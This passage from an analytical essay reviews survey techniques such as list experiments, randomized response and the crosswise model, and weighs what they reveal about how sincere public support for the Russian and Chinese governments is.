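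The method also assumes that the ruler's name affects ratings only through people's feelings about the ruler. The name can also carry information, for instance that the policy is likely to become law. If everyone already knows that the ruler backs the policy, adding the name has no effect, and people who love or hate the ruler will appear indifferent. In an autocracy, people who are afraid to criticise the ruler may also be afraid to give a low rating to a policy with the ruler's name on it, and the researchers would wrongly count their caution as affection for the ruler.

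Implicit association tests infer attitudes from reaction times. Respondents sort words as fast as they can. In one round they press the same key for "government" and pleasant words, and in another they press the same key for "government" and unpleasant words. Faster sorting in the pleasant round counts as a positive attitude. Hickel's *Support for government in China* quotes a 2022 study in which Huang, Intawan and Nicholson found that Chinese respondents' implicit trust in the government was similar to their stated trust, and concluded that this trust was largely genuine. Reaction times are hard to fake, but people who have heard the government praised every day for decades may link the words quickly without having judged the government. The test also does not produce a percentage of supporters to compare with the 90 per cent in direct surveys.

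Chen, Putterman and Ramos-Toro (2023), in *Gauging Preference for Democracy in Absence of Free Speech*, built a task that avoids political words. Participants join groups of five that can win money by answering a hard question correctly. Before seeing the question, each person chooses whether the group should use the majority's answer or the answer of one member the researchers appoint as an "authority". Among 1,107 émigrés from China, Hong Kong and Taiwan living in North America, those who preferred the majority also tended to say they preferred democracy. The link was robust but weak, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation in stated views. Researchers can therefore use the task to compare large groups, but can learn little from it about any one person. The task also measures a preference for majority decisions, which a person may have while still approving of the Chinese government.

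### The Mississippi referendum

Researchers usually assume that whichever method finds more embarrassing behaviour is more accurate, but a referendum gave them a record to check against. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a "personhood" amendment, which would have declared that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before, 44 per cent of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6 per cent voted against it. Polls on the rest of the ballot were not similarly wrong, so apparently many conservative voters had been unwilling to admit that they would vote "no".

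Rosenfeld and colleagues chose 19 counties where the "no" vote had been unexpectedly high and telephoned people listed in official records as having voted. Most respondents answered one or two indirect questions and then the direct one. In these counties 65.3 per cent had actually voted "no", but only 30.5 per cent of respondents said so when asked directly, while 45.4 per cent claimed to have voted "yes" and almost a fifth would not say or did not know. The table gives the average error in the estimated "no" vote across the counties, after weighting.

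| Method | Respondents | Average error in the "no" vote (points) | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | −24 | 19% |
| List experiment | 1,352 | −15 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | +7 | under 1% |
| Randomized response (coin) | 943 | +4 | 13% |

Randomized response came closest to the actual vote and was the most precise of the indirect methods. With samples of equal size, the endorsement experiment's standard errors were about twice as large. The list experiment recovered less than half of the hidden "no" votes and failed Blair and Imai's test for design effects. Most of the evidence in research on autocracies comes from list experiments, and if they can miss that much concealment in Mississippi, they may miss some in Russia or China.

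The coin method's accuracy may be partly luck. In a practice round, respondents were told to say "yes" if their coin had landed on heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have said "yes", but about 9 per cent of those who answered said "no". If these people were guessing, and guessers say "yes" half the time, then about 18 per cent of those who answered were guessing. The formula treats a group that says "yes" half the time as all "no" voters, so guessers raise the estimated "no" vote. Removing them would lower the estimate from 63 per cent to about 55, ten points below the actual result. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no link across counties between wrong answers in the practice round and the estimated "no" vote, which counts against this explanation, although most of the counties had few respondents.

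When the interviewers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65 per cent of those who answered said heads, though about half would be expected. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the vote assuming that some people had answered "heads" without tossing a coin, and got a "no" vote of 54.9 per cent. Even on this assumption, the coin method was still much more accurate than the direct question.

Earlier studies had been less favourable. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tested randomized response on voter turnout and doubted that respondents had carried it out properly. Rosenfeld and colleagues think their own respondents did better because they could practise and had only one question to remember, whereas Holbrook and Krosnick's device chose between two questions, as Warner's does. According to *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022), a 2005 meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders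 and colleagues covered six studies in which the true answers were known. In these, randomized response came substantially closer to the truth than direct questions but still underestimated the sensitive trait.

### Catching people who cheat at dice

County totals are an imperfect test because false denials and false admissions can cancel out. Researchers have to know the truth about each person to separate these errors.

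Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, used two dice games to measure cheating, then tested whether participants would admit to it. They recruited about 6,500 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and analysed 6,152 of them. In one game, participants privately predicted the roll of a die and won two dollars if they reported that they had been right. One person in six should win by chance, so the researchers calculated from the surplus of winners that about 25 per cent had cheated. In the other game, participants won if they reported rolling a six. The computer recorded each roll, so the researchers knew exactly who had lied, which was about 5 per cent. They later asked participants whether they had reported honestly. They asked some directly and others through forced response, the crosswise model or an unrelated-question design, in which chance decides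 whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one.

In the prediction game, only 10 per cent of the cheats confessed when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated-question design raised the figure to 15 per cent, but that increase could be due to chance. The crosswise model got nearly 30 per cent of cheats to confess and put the total cheating rate at about 15 per cent, closer to the truth than any other method. But it also classified about 11 per cent of the honest players as cheats. In the other game, where few people cheated, it overstated cheating by about 8 percentage points, while the direct question was accurate. Counting both kinds of error, Höglinger and Jann concluded that none of the indirect methods beat the direct question.

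The forced-response estimate for the second game was slightly below zero. This can happen only if too few people give the forced "yes", so some participants must have refused to call themselves cheats when instructed to. This safe-answer problem appeared even though an honest confession would not have cost anyone money.

An anonymous online worker who cheated for two dollars has little to fear from admitting it, so the experiment is a better test of whether people follow instructions than of whether privacy reassures people who are afraid. Some cheats may also have convinced themselves that they had guessed correctly, and no survey method can overcome that. Neither limitation easily explains the false confessions. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) found more of them by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost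 no one in Germany has experienced. The crosswise model produced estimates that 8 per cent had received a donor organ and 5 per cent had had Chagas disease, an infection. When people were asked directly, none of 548 reported a transplant and 2 of 547 reported the disease.

### Guessing or candour?

The likeliest cause of these phantom patients is people who don't understand the crosswise question, or don't care, and pick an answer at random. Someone who picks at random says "same" half the time, and the formula counts that person as half a "yes". If a share γ of respondents guess, Sayed and colleagues show that the expected error is

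γ × (0.5 − π)

Guessing therefore pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent. If nobody has the trait and 16 per cent of people guess, the estimate will be 8 per cent, which is the figure for donor organs. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that 12 to 30 per cent of respondents in crosswise surveys are inattentive. Höglinger and Diekmann could not trace their false positives to a single cause. They suspect a mixture, including slightly inaccurate frequencies for the harmless questions and people rushing through the instructions.

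Random counts in a list experiment have the same effect. If a fifth of respondents guess, a government with 90 per cent support again comes out at 82. So if a list experiment and a crosswise survey both put support 8 points below the direct answers, their agreement is weak evidence that anybody is hiding opposition, because both may be measuring inattention.

Researchers can correct for guessing if they know how common it is. Atsusaka and Stevenson add an "anchor" question about something that no respondent has done, such as paying a bribe to jump a waiting list for an organ transplant. If the crosswise model finds this in 10 per cent of people, 20 per cent must be guessing. An estimate of 82 per cent support would become (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90, or 90 per cent. The correction assumes that people guess as often on the anchor question as on the real one. That may be wrong if the question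 about the government frightens some people into picking at random.

In four doping surveys of 325 to 915 elite athletes each, Sayed and colleagues instead used a harmless anchor question. They asked whether the athlete held a licence, which all of them must have, and fixed the memorised numbers so that the right answer was certain. This was not fully reliable, because some athletes did not know that their association had obtained a licence for them. Their other method gives less weight to people who finish very quickly. In the doping data, fast respondents' answers were closer to 50 per cent, which is consistent with more of them guessing.

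Meisters and colleagues defend the crosswise model. They compared direct answers with the extended crosswise model on eight statements in a sample of 6,504 German adults. They included statements for which guessing and greater candour would push the estimate in opposite directions, to tell the two apart.

| Statement | Direct (%) | Crosswise (%) | Change if people are more candid | Change if people guess |
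|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not returned a borrowed item | 39.3 | 48.0 | up | up |
| Has illegally dumped rubbish | 21.5 | 27.6 | up | up |
| Sometimes lies | 71.4 | 67.4 | up | down |
| Has kept excess change | 58.8 | 63.8 | up | down |
| Has stepped in to stop violence against women or children | 40.3 | 30.0 | down | up |
| Volunteers in the social sector | 32.8 | 25.5 | down | up |
| Voted in the last federal election | 84.0 | 76.4 | down | down |
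| Goes for regular medical check-ups | 70.3 | 59.5 | down | down |

The middle four rows best test whether guessing explains the results. Under the crosswise model, fewer people claimed to have stopped violence or to volunteer, whereas guessing would have raised both figures. The other two differences, on lying and excess change, are small enough to be due to chance. Meisters and colleagues conclude that random answering may play a small part in the model's results but cannot be the main reason for them. The evidence is good for statements that make people look generous but inconclusive for common failings.

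Their own check also found problems. The estimate for voting was 86 per cent in the half of the sample given the two-month birthday statement and 66 per cent in the half given the ten-month statement. The estimates for lying and excess change differed similarly. In each case, too many people in the ten-month group had said that exactly one statement was true.

Support for a popular government fits the last two rows of the table, because it is both common and the approved answer. Greater candour and guessing would both lower the estimate, so the pattern that Meisters and colleagues found elsewhere cannot show which one is responsible in Russia or China. To find out how much guessing alone lowers the figure, a researcher there would need an anchor question or an equally popular statement that nobody has reason to fake.

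*Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021) tested deliberate lying by surveying 1,946 university students about a sensitive driving behaviour and instructing some of them to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. Students also found the crosswise question harder to fake. This supports the claim that the crosswise model has no obvious safe answer, though these students faked because they were told to, not because they were afraid.

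### Why authoritarian states have seen so little of this

In theory, randomized response and the crosswise model suit surveys in autocracies because they protect people better than direct questions and are usually more precise than list experiments. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, include randomized response among the methods that scholars have proposed for such countries, but the studies of trust in the Chinese government that they discuss rely mostly on list experiments, implicit tests and rates of missing answers. Researchers do not appear to have published a randomized-response or crosswise estimate of support for the government in either Russia or China.

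Part of the reason is practical. Li and colleagues note that experimental surveys are expensive, that researchers in authoritarian states often cannot run them, and that many have to settle for online samples that cover only part of the population. Online respondents have no interviewer to explain a coin toss. In the German study, 12.7 per cent of the people who started the crosswise questionnaire dropped out, compared with 1.9 per cent of those asked directly. If dropouts are more cautious or less educated than the rest, the method loses some of the people it is meant to reassure.

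Trust is a harder problem. A person who suspects that the phone records everything has no reason to trust a virtual die on its screen. A real coin avoids this, but the respondent must still believe that a "disloyal" answer is harmless because officials will understand that the coin may have dictated it. People who doubt this can refuse, guess or give the safe answer. In a forced-response survey, refusals to say the disloyal words would make the government look more popular than it is, whereas guessing in a crosswise survey would make it look less popular. The two methods could therefore give quite different figures for the same population with the same opinions.

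Researchers have used these methods in difficult places, but on other subjects. Höglinger and Diekmann mention a crosswise survey of illicit drug use in Iran, and Rosenfeld and colleagues report that randomized response worked in a setting where gambling with dice was common and people presumably understood the device. Drug use is illegal, but admitting to it does not criticize the people in power. Crosswise questions and list experiments about the government are harder to run because they must print the sensitive statement in full. Chen and colleagues ran their study in China through Wenjuanxing, a survey platform that bans questions harmful to national security or to the interests of the party, the state or the government, and they left out the politically sensitive questions.

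They could check their method only where people could answer the political question freely. Among émigrés and in a sample of 491 Americans, choosing the majority went with a stated preference for democracy. For their 489 participants in mainland China, they had only the choice between majority and authority, with nothing to check it against. The other tests described here have the same limitation. They took place in Mississippi, among American online workers, or among German panel members and students, so they show how often people misunderstand or disobey a method when they have little to fear. No validation study has yet shown how these methods perform when respondents think the police may read their answers.

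## How much of the Russian government's approval is sincere?

Most of the list experiments on support for authoritarian governments that Blair and colleagues collected came from Russia, where researchers have also run placebo lists to measure the method's own error. The fullest series of experiments used the Levada Center, which the state has labelled a foreign agent since 2016. Levada asks Russians every month whether they approve of Vladimir Putin's work as president, and in 2024 between 85 and 87 per cent said yes, according to IStories' *Is Putin's Popular Support Real* (2024).

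Frye and colleagues began the series in January 2015 with the list experiment that estimated support for Putin at 81 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when people were asked directly. The control names were Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. A second list, with Joseph Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev and Boris Yeltsin as the control names, gave 79 per cent. Each list estimate had a margin of error of about 10 points, so any one of them was consistent with a true gap of almost nothing or of 15 points. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin's support was largely genuine.

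### The gap widens

The researchers went back to the question in November 2020, when Putin's approval had fallen to 63 per cent. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny that August. The authorities arrested him when he returned to Russia in January 2021, and police detained many protesters. Opposition had visibly become more dangerous, so people had more reason to lie to a pollster. Levada interviewed about 1,600 people face to face in each wave of the survey.

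| Survey | Approve of Putin when asked directly | List estimates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 86% | 81%, 79% | 5, 7 |
| March 2015 | 88% | 80%, 79% | 8, 9 |
| November 2020 | 63% | 54%, 50% | 9, 13 |
| February 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40%, 44% | 23, 19 |
| June 2021 | 69% | 46%, 48% | 23, 21 |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63%, 55% | 21, 29 |

If the list experiments are taken at face value, well under half of the country supported the president in early 2021, and 20 to 30 per cent of Russians hid their opposition after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The direct answers alone are evidence against the idea that fear makes everybody say yes, because approval fell by more than 20 points between 2015 and 2020, and more than a third of respondents withheld their approval in face-to-face interviews in the winter of 2020–21.

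### Fidel Castro as a control

Frye and colleagues ran a placebo list in 2015, adding the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, to the names of Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela. They repeated it in 2021 but replaced Lukashenko, whose crackdown on protesters in Belarus had made him a more sensitive subject, with the former president of Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev. They also ran placebo lists for Brezhnev and for Pavel Grudinin, the Communist Party's candidate for president in 2018, and a similar list for Navalny, the only one of these figures whose supporters had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

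| Person | Survey | Support when asked directly | List estimates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40%, 23% | 14, 31 |
| Navalny | February 2021 | 20% | 21%, 15% | −1, 5 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |

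In 2021 the list experiments lowered estimated support for Castro and Brezhnev by about as much as for Putin. They lowered Grudinin's by less, but only 30 per cent had supported him when asked directly. Fear should have made his support higher on the list than in direct answers, because he had run against Putin and people nervous about supporting him should have been more willing to count him on a list than to name him to an interviewer.

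In June 2022, Frye and colleagues tested whether lists of politicians were especially prone to this error by using lists of statements instead. The control items included "I am satisfied with my income level", and the extra item was "I support the activities of Vladimir Putin". The gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so unpopular politicians on the list were not the cause.

### Concealment or undercounting

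If the list experiments are accurate, 20 or more points of Putin's approval in 2021 and 2022 were false. But Russians must then also have been faking support for Castro and Brezhnev at about the same rate as for Putin, and faking it for Castro much more in 2021 than in 2015. They must also have felt safe admitting support for Navalny, whom the state had just put in prison, because his support was hardly any higher in the list experiment than when people were asked directly.

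The alternative is that the lists suffer from artificial deflation, meaning they undercount support. This assumes mainly that Russians had no reason to lie about Castro, Brezhnev or Grudinin. Putin may then have been about as popular as the polls showed. Navalny would also have been more popular than he looked, because undercounting should have pulled his list figures well below the direct ones, and it did not. In 2021 the placebo lists recovered about three-fifths of the support that people stated directly. If the same was true for Navalny, his list average of roughly 20 per cent would mean that about a third of Russians supported him. The three Navalny estimates are too noisy to give that figure much weight, but it illustrates what deflation would imply. These data may contain hidden opposition, which may be easier to see in Navalny's support than in Putin's missing support.

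Frye and colleagues prefer the deflation reading because its assumption is simpler and more plausible, but they say that some bias in the direct answers may remain. In an earlier memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, they also noted that undercounting might differ from one politician to the next for unknown reasons. That would undermine both readings, because the lists could not measure anybody's support.

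The June 2022 results give some support to this last possibility. Adding back the points that Castro lost on the matching list raises Putin's support to 63 + 14 = 77 per cent on the list of leaders and 55 + 31 = 86 per cent on the list of statements, which average close to the direct 84. Assuming instead that each list loses a fixed proportion of support gives a plausible 85 per cent for the list of leaders but an impossible 129 for the statements. Nobody knows which correction is right. Even if adding back the points is right, each corrected figure has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, and together they are consistent with true support anywhere from the low 70s upwards. The placebo lists therefore make it unlikely that a quarter of Russians were hiding their opposition to Putin in 2022, but they can't rule out that a tenth were.

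Castro may also be a poor placebo for Putin. Supporting Castro probably means little to most Russians, so some may tell an interviewer they support him and then not bother to count him on the list. Fewer people would probably overlook their own president. If so, Castro's gap overstates the undercounting for Putin, and more of Putin's gap is real concealment than the comparison suggests. I don't think the published lists can settle this, because a proper placebo would have to be as familiar as Putin and as safe to discuss as Castro.

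Frye and colleagues also don't know why the undercounting grew after 2015. By 2020, Levada's interviewers had switched from pen and paper to tablets, and Levada had taken over randomly assigning people to lists, though the groups look balanced. The share of people who supported nobody on the control list had barely changed. Using a tablet could make respondents more hurried or more suspicious. Only suspicion would lead them to hide their views, and it is hard to see why they would hide their views of Castro.

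The change in approval is easier to interpret than its level if the undercounting stayed about the same. Between June 2021 and June 2022, direct approval rose 15 points, from 69 to 84 per cent, and the list estimates rose from 46 or 48 per cent to 63. Approval after the invasion seems to have grown about as much in private as in public.

### Does a forgotten answer count as support?

Scholars IStories asked about the study in August 2024 disagreed about what it proved. The political scientist Margarita Zavadskaya accepted the deflation reading and found it strange that Navalny would be a safe subject and Brezhnev a sensitive one. The sociologist Grigory Yudin objected that Frye and colleagues had no grounds for treating the direct answer as the true one. He asked what kind of support it is if people support a politician when an interviewer names him but leave him out when they count the politicians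 they support. Yudin thinks Russians hear a question about Putin as a request to display loyalty, so the number who "really" support him is meaningless.

Yudin's objection does not support the view that people are concealing their opinions, since nobody demands a display of loyalty to Castro, but it does matter for consent. A direct question may collect a good deal of approval that is neither a lie nor a strong conviction, and a list question, which takes some effort to answer, may miss it. In the same article, a sociologist from the Public Sociology Laboratory, a Russian research group, raised the related doubt that people may choose Putin sincerely but do so because they fear that anything else would be worse.

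### Support for the war in Ukraine

On 4 April 2022, nearly six weeks after the invasion, Chapkovski and Schaub used a list to ask 3,000 Russians about the war itself. They recruited respondents on Toloka, a Russian website that pays people for small tasks. The control items were monthly payments to poor families, the legalisation of same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. Half the sample also saw "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". When asked directly, 68 per cent supported these actions, but the list estimate was 53 per cent. Chapkovski and Schaub concluded that respondents were hiding their views.

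Chapkovski and Schaub do not report using a placebo list, and one might well have produced a gap of 15 points. Levada's placebo lists gave gaps of 9 to 31 points. Random counting would move 68 per cent only a few points towards 50, but the list would give 53 per cent if about a fifth of these paid workers had entered the same number whichever list they saw. Chapkovski and Schaub removed about 100 people who failed an attention check, but the check would not necessarily catch workers who read the question and then chose a number in the middle of the range.

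The error could also go in the other direction. Frye and colleagues mention a list experiment with Russian online samples that inflated support for Putin. If lists on Toloka do the same, Chapkovski and Schaub's 15-point gap understates concealment. Without a placebo on Toloka, the gap could reflect no concealment or a great deal of it.

Differences between groups of respondents are better evidence of concealment, because simple undercounting should affect every group. Chapkovski and Schaub found that among people who disliked taking risks, 66 per cent supported the war when asked directly, compared with 46 per cent in the list experiment. Among those more willing to take risks, the method made little difference. We would expect this pattern if people were hiding their views out of fear. However, if the two groups were equal in size, an average gap of 15 points implies a gap of about 10 points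 among the more risk-tolerant, and list experiments of this size cannot reliably distinguish a 20-point gap from a 10-point one.

A later survey of theirs suggests that conformity plays a part as well as fear. Among people who got most of their news from television, 87 per cent supported the war when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated the same level of support for them as for everyone else. If both groups had undercounted at the same rate, the television audience would still have shown more support. Either these viewers were repeating what they took to be the approved opinion, or they made more counting mistakes than others.

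Toloka's workers are younger, more urban and better educated than Russians overall. When Chapkovski and Schaub weighted the April sample by sex, age and education, estimated support was 71 per cent when people were asked directly and 61 per cent in the list experiment, which cut the gap to 10 points. In *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022), they reported the same two percentages from different data. In every estimate, more than half of the sample supported the armed forces' actions.

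Using several indirect methods on the same population would be a stronger test, because the methods have different sources of error. Frye, Hale, Reuter and Rosenfeld did this in a 2024 working paper, summarised in *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments* (Elinder, Erixson and Hammar, 2026). Levada interviewed a national panel in three waves before and after the invasion, and the researchers used list experiments, endorsement experiments and randomized response. Political surveys in autocracies generally do not use randomized response. The researchers found that direct questions may slightly overstate support for the war but largely capture what people think. Opponents of the government did not drop out of the panel in unusual numbers. Slightly more people answered "don't know" to sensitive questions, which the researchers attributed mainly to uncertainty.

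### The rally after Crimea

Henry Hale was more sceptical about an earlier surge in approval, when support for Putin rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade* (2021), he found that three-quarters of the people who rallied to Putin were dissembling in some way.

Hale could detect this because a panel survey had questioned the same people in 2012 and 2015. Hale's *Supplementary Materials* (2021) define a rallier as somebody who did not report voting for Putin in 2012 but said in 2015 that they would now vote for him. The 2015 survey asked them again how they had voted in 2012. Ralliers who now claimed to have voted for Putin that year were classed as "dissembling", and those who stuck to their earlier answer as "sincere". This comparison involves no counting, so artificial deflation cannot affect it.

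Inferring insincerity from misreported past votes has other weaknesses. People often misremember a past vote to suit their present opinion, and an honest convert to Putin might do so. Some might have voted for him in 2012 and been unwilling to say so at the time. Even a deliberate lie about an old vote need not mean that the present support is false. Hale therefore added an experiment on present attitudes, and *Increased but Insincere Support* (Costik 2022) reports that it showed the dissemblers were insincere about these too. Hale's evidence also included a list experiment. Frye and colleagues borrowed their statement format from Hale, and that format produced the 31-point gap for Castro. Hale's list may also contain some deflation, though the results are not directly comparable because Hale used four control items and Frye and colleagues used three.

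Many dissemblers may have been mild sympathisers who joined what had become the normal opinion and misreported their past to match. They do not look much like frightened opponents, since people who had rated Putin's personal qualities highly in 2012 were more likely to become dissembling ralliers, but a high rating did not predict sincere rallying. Between the two surveys, the share of Russians who believed that a majority backed Putin rose from 47 to 84 per cent. Hale does not argue that all rallying is insincere.

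The finding also does not apply to all of Putin's supporters. If the ralliers account for the 20-point rise, three-quarters of them are about 15 per cent of the population. That is larger than the gaps of 5 to 9 points Frye and colleagues found in 2015, though the margin of error for each gap was wide enough to include 15 points. Frye and colleagues note that list experiments have generally found more concealment about voting for Putin than about supporting him.

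### Evidence from questions that are safer to answer

More recent work has relied less on list experiments. Elinder and colleagues compared Levada's polls from just before and about a month after the invasion of Ukraine and found that approval of Putin rose by 13 points. Optimism about the country's future also rose, and fewer people wanted to emigrate. Emigration by Putin's critics could not explain the change, because even a high estimate of a million departures amounts to less than 1 per cent of the population.

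In September 2022 the government began conscripting men for the war, and approval fell until the mobilisation ended. Elinder and colleagues take this as a sign that many Russians dared to answer truthfully even in wartime. It is good evidence that ordinary supporters will complain when a policy threatens their families. But people who had opposed the war all along and hid it could have said they approved of the government every month.

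*Measuring Rally Effects Under Authoritarianism* (Parviainen and Pyle, 2026) tracks the life satisfaction of the same Russians from 2013 to 2024 instead of using political questions, and adjusts for changes in their material and personal circumstances. Satisfaction rose after the invasion. The rise was larger in regions with arms industries, much smaller near the front, and at first smaller in Moscow and St Petersburg. This pattern would be unlikely if all respondents were trying to please an interviewer. But life satisfaction is an indirect measure of support for a war, and by 2024 the differences between groups were shrinking and more people were refusing to answer.

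When a question gives people an easy way not to answer, many more of them decline and far fewer declare support. From April 2022 to April 2023, between 77 and 82 per cent of Levada's respondents supported the armed forces' actions. Re: Russia (2025) analysed polls that explicitly let people say they were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support in these polls was about 62 per cent in spring 2022 and about 50 per cent by October 2025. Over the same period, the share avoiding the question rose from 31 to 39 per cent, leaving only about one person in ten openly opposed to the war. Some of those who avoided the question must have been indifferent or undecided. But a list experiment would not show the drop in declared support, because it still requires respondents to give a number.

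Repeating the Russian experiments has become harder. Sanctions prevented Elinder and colleagues from obtaining Levada's data after April 2023. Chapkovski told the German science news service idw that a survey he ran in December 2022 was among the last of its kind on Toloka, which now filters out political questions.

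## How much of the Chinese government's approval is sincere?

When survey researchers ask Chinese citizens directly, about 90 per cent say they trust or support the central government, almost regardless of the year or type of survey. List experiments on similar questions have given figures from 62 to 88 per cent. Some scholars conclude that many respondents hide their opposition, while others conclude that most answers are truthful. As in Russia, much of the disagreement is about whether list experiments work.

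### The experiments side by side

The political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that 92 per cent of respondents said directly that they trusted the central government, while the list experiment produced an estimate of 88 per cent. Tang, however, wrote in *The “Surprise” of Authoritarian Resilience in China* (2018), an essay for *American Affairs*, that 8 to 10 per cent of respondents had hidden their unhappiness with the government.

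Later researchers mostly worked online. Li, Shi and Zhu, in *The Faces of China's Online Labor Markets*, recruited 1,419 adults in the summer of 2016 through Zhubajie, a website where people sell design work and other services. Only 10 per cent said directly that they distrusted central government leaders, but the figure from the list experiment was 38 per cent. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in a web survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Truex reports that the gaps were 24.5 to 26.5 points in the version published in 2019, so choices in the analysis apparently moved the result by several points.

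Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users between April and June 2018, just after China removed its two-term limit on the presidency. They asked about the central government, local government and the end of the term limit. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick then ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 new respondents each time.

Another list experiment concerns only local officials. Li, Lü and colleagues used responses from face-to-face interviews in a 2015 national household survey and compared them with answers to a direct question in a similar 2014 survey.

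| Study | When | Sample and mode | Question | Direct | List | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 2012–13 | National, face to face | Trusts central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li, Lü and colleagues | 2014 (direct), 2015 (list) | National, face to face; 12,156 for the list | Trusts county officials | 38% | 23% | 14 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | 2016 | 1,419, online | Trusts central leaders | 90% | 62% | 28 |
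| Robinson and Tannenberg | By early 2018 | Online | Confidence in national government | about 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018 | 1,602, online | Trusts central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| | | | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| | | | Supports ending the term limit (excluding neutral answers) | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| Carter and colleagues | June and November 2020 | About 2,000 each time, online | Supports Xi Jinping | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
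| | | | Government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% | 25–29 |
| | | | System of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

Some differences between the rows have causes other than candour. Nicholson and Huang suggest that trust may really have fallen between 2012 and 2018 and that the question may have become more sensitive. Online samples also leave out many older, rural and less educated people. Li, Shi and Zhu found that their online recruits trusted both national and local government less than people in national surveys did. Internet users in those national surveys also trusted government less than other respondents.

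Tang's lists may also have done a poor job of hiding people's answers. Carter and colleagues point out that some control items were easy to check, such as attending a sports match once a week, and that interviewers in China have seen respondents count items on their fingers. If respondents feared that the interviewer could work out their answers, the 4-point gap is too small. The gaps in online surveys may instead be too large because of careless counting. Truex warns that some online respondents are in effect professional survey takers who rush, and that bots are a growing problem.

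The experiment on county officials used a national sample and face-to-face interviews and still found a gap of 14 points, so the gaps are not limited to internet panels. The 14-point figure is approximate, though. Respondents to the direct question gave a rating from 0 to 10, and Li, Lü and colleagues counted 6 or more as trust, so a different cut-off would change the gap. The list also placed county officials beside doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and some people who would give an official 6 out of 10 might not count that official as trusted when compared with those professions.

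### How precise are the smaller studies?

Nicholson and Huang's estimates have very wide margins of error. They put trust in the central government at 76.7 per cent, with a range of 56 to 97, and trust in local government at 67.0 per cent, with a range of 46 to 88. The 14-point gap for the central government is therefore consistent with no concealment, and the data cannot show that people overstate their trust in the central government more than their trust in local government. Nicholson and Huang's conclusion that a majority trusts the central government is safer, because even the bottom of the range is above half.

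Nicholson and Huang's most striking result is that they found no majority for ending the presidential term limit. Among people who took a side, 60 per cent said directly that they supported ending it, but the estimate from the list experiment was 37 per cent, with a range of 18 to 57 per cent. The 23-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain, and it depends on leaving out the 464 people who chose "neither support nor oppose". Estimated support among those people was 44 per cent, with a range of 19 to 70 per cent. Nicholson and Huang interpret most of them as quiet opponents, despite that wide range.

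The result changes when the neutral respondents are included. Without weighting, about 42 per cent of the whole sample declared support for ending the limit, and the lists imply that about 39 per cent held that view. Some declared supporters may have been insincere, but about as many real supporters seem to have chosen the neutral answer. Nearly three in ten respondents openly opposed one of Xi Jinping's most important political changes within months of it. People who can choose a neutral answer have less need to lie, which may be why the direct question about the term limit gave such different results from the questions about trust, which offered no neutral answer.

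Li, Shi and Zhu also asked a sensitive question about bribery, which helps to show whether their list undercounted. Asked directly, 32 per cent said they had bribed an official, while the list estimate was 47 per cent. If people had simply lost track of items on the longer list, the list estimate would have been lower than the direct one. Random counting would raise the estimates of both bribery and distrust, but about 70 per cent of the sample would have had to count at random to raise distrust from 10 per cent to 38, and more than 80 per cent to raise bribery from 32 per cent to 47. A list with this many respondents typically has a margin of about 10 points, so neither list estimate is exact, but some respondents were probably more candid on the list.

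### The two surveys of 2020

Carter and colleagues make the fullest case for large-scale concealment. A market research company recruited respondents to match the 2010 census on age, sex, income and province. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership" on a seven-point scale, and later saw the same statements in lists with three harmless ones. The researchers chose harmless statements that nobody could easily check, such as being a sports fan.

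When asked directly in June 2020, 94 per cent agreed that they supported Xi, 91 per cent that the government worked for the people and 86 per cent that China's system of government was better than any other they could think of. The November figures were similar. The list estimates for the same statements were 65 to 70 per cent, about 65 per cent and just over 50 per cent respectively. Two separate samples gave much the same results, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

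The paper gives the average overstatement as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion, without explaining the difference. USC Dornsife, the college where the researchers worked, announced the result as "up to" 28.5 points. The rounded figures for the three statements about support imply an average of nearly 30, so 28.5 appears more accurate.

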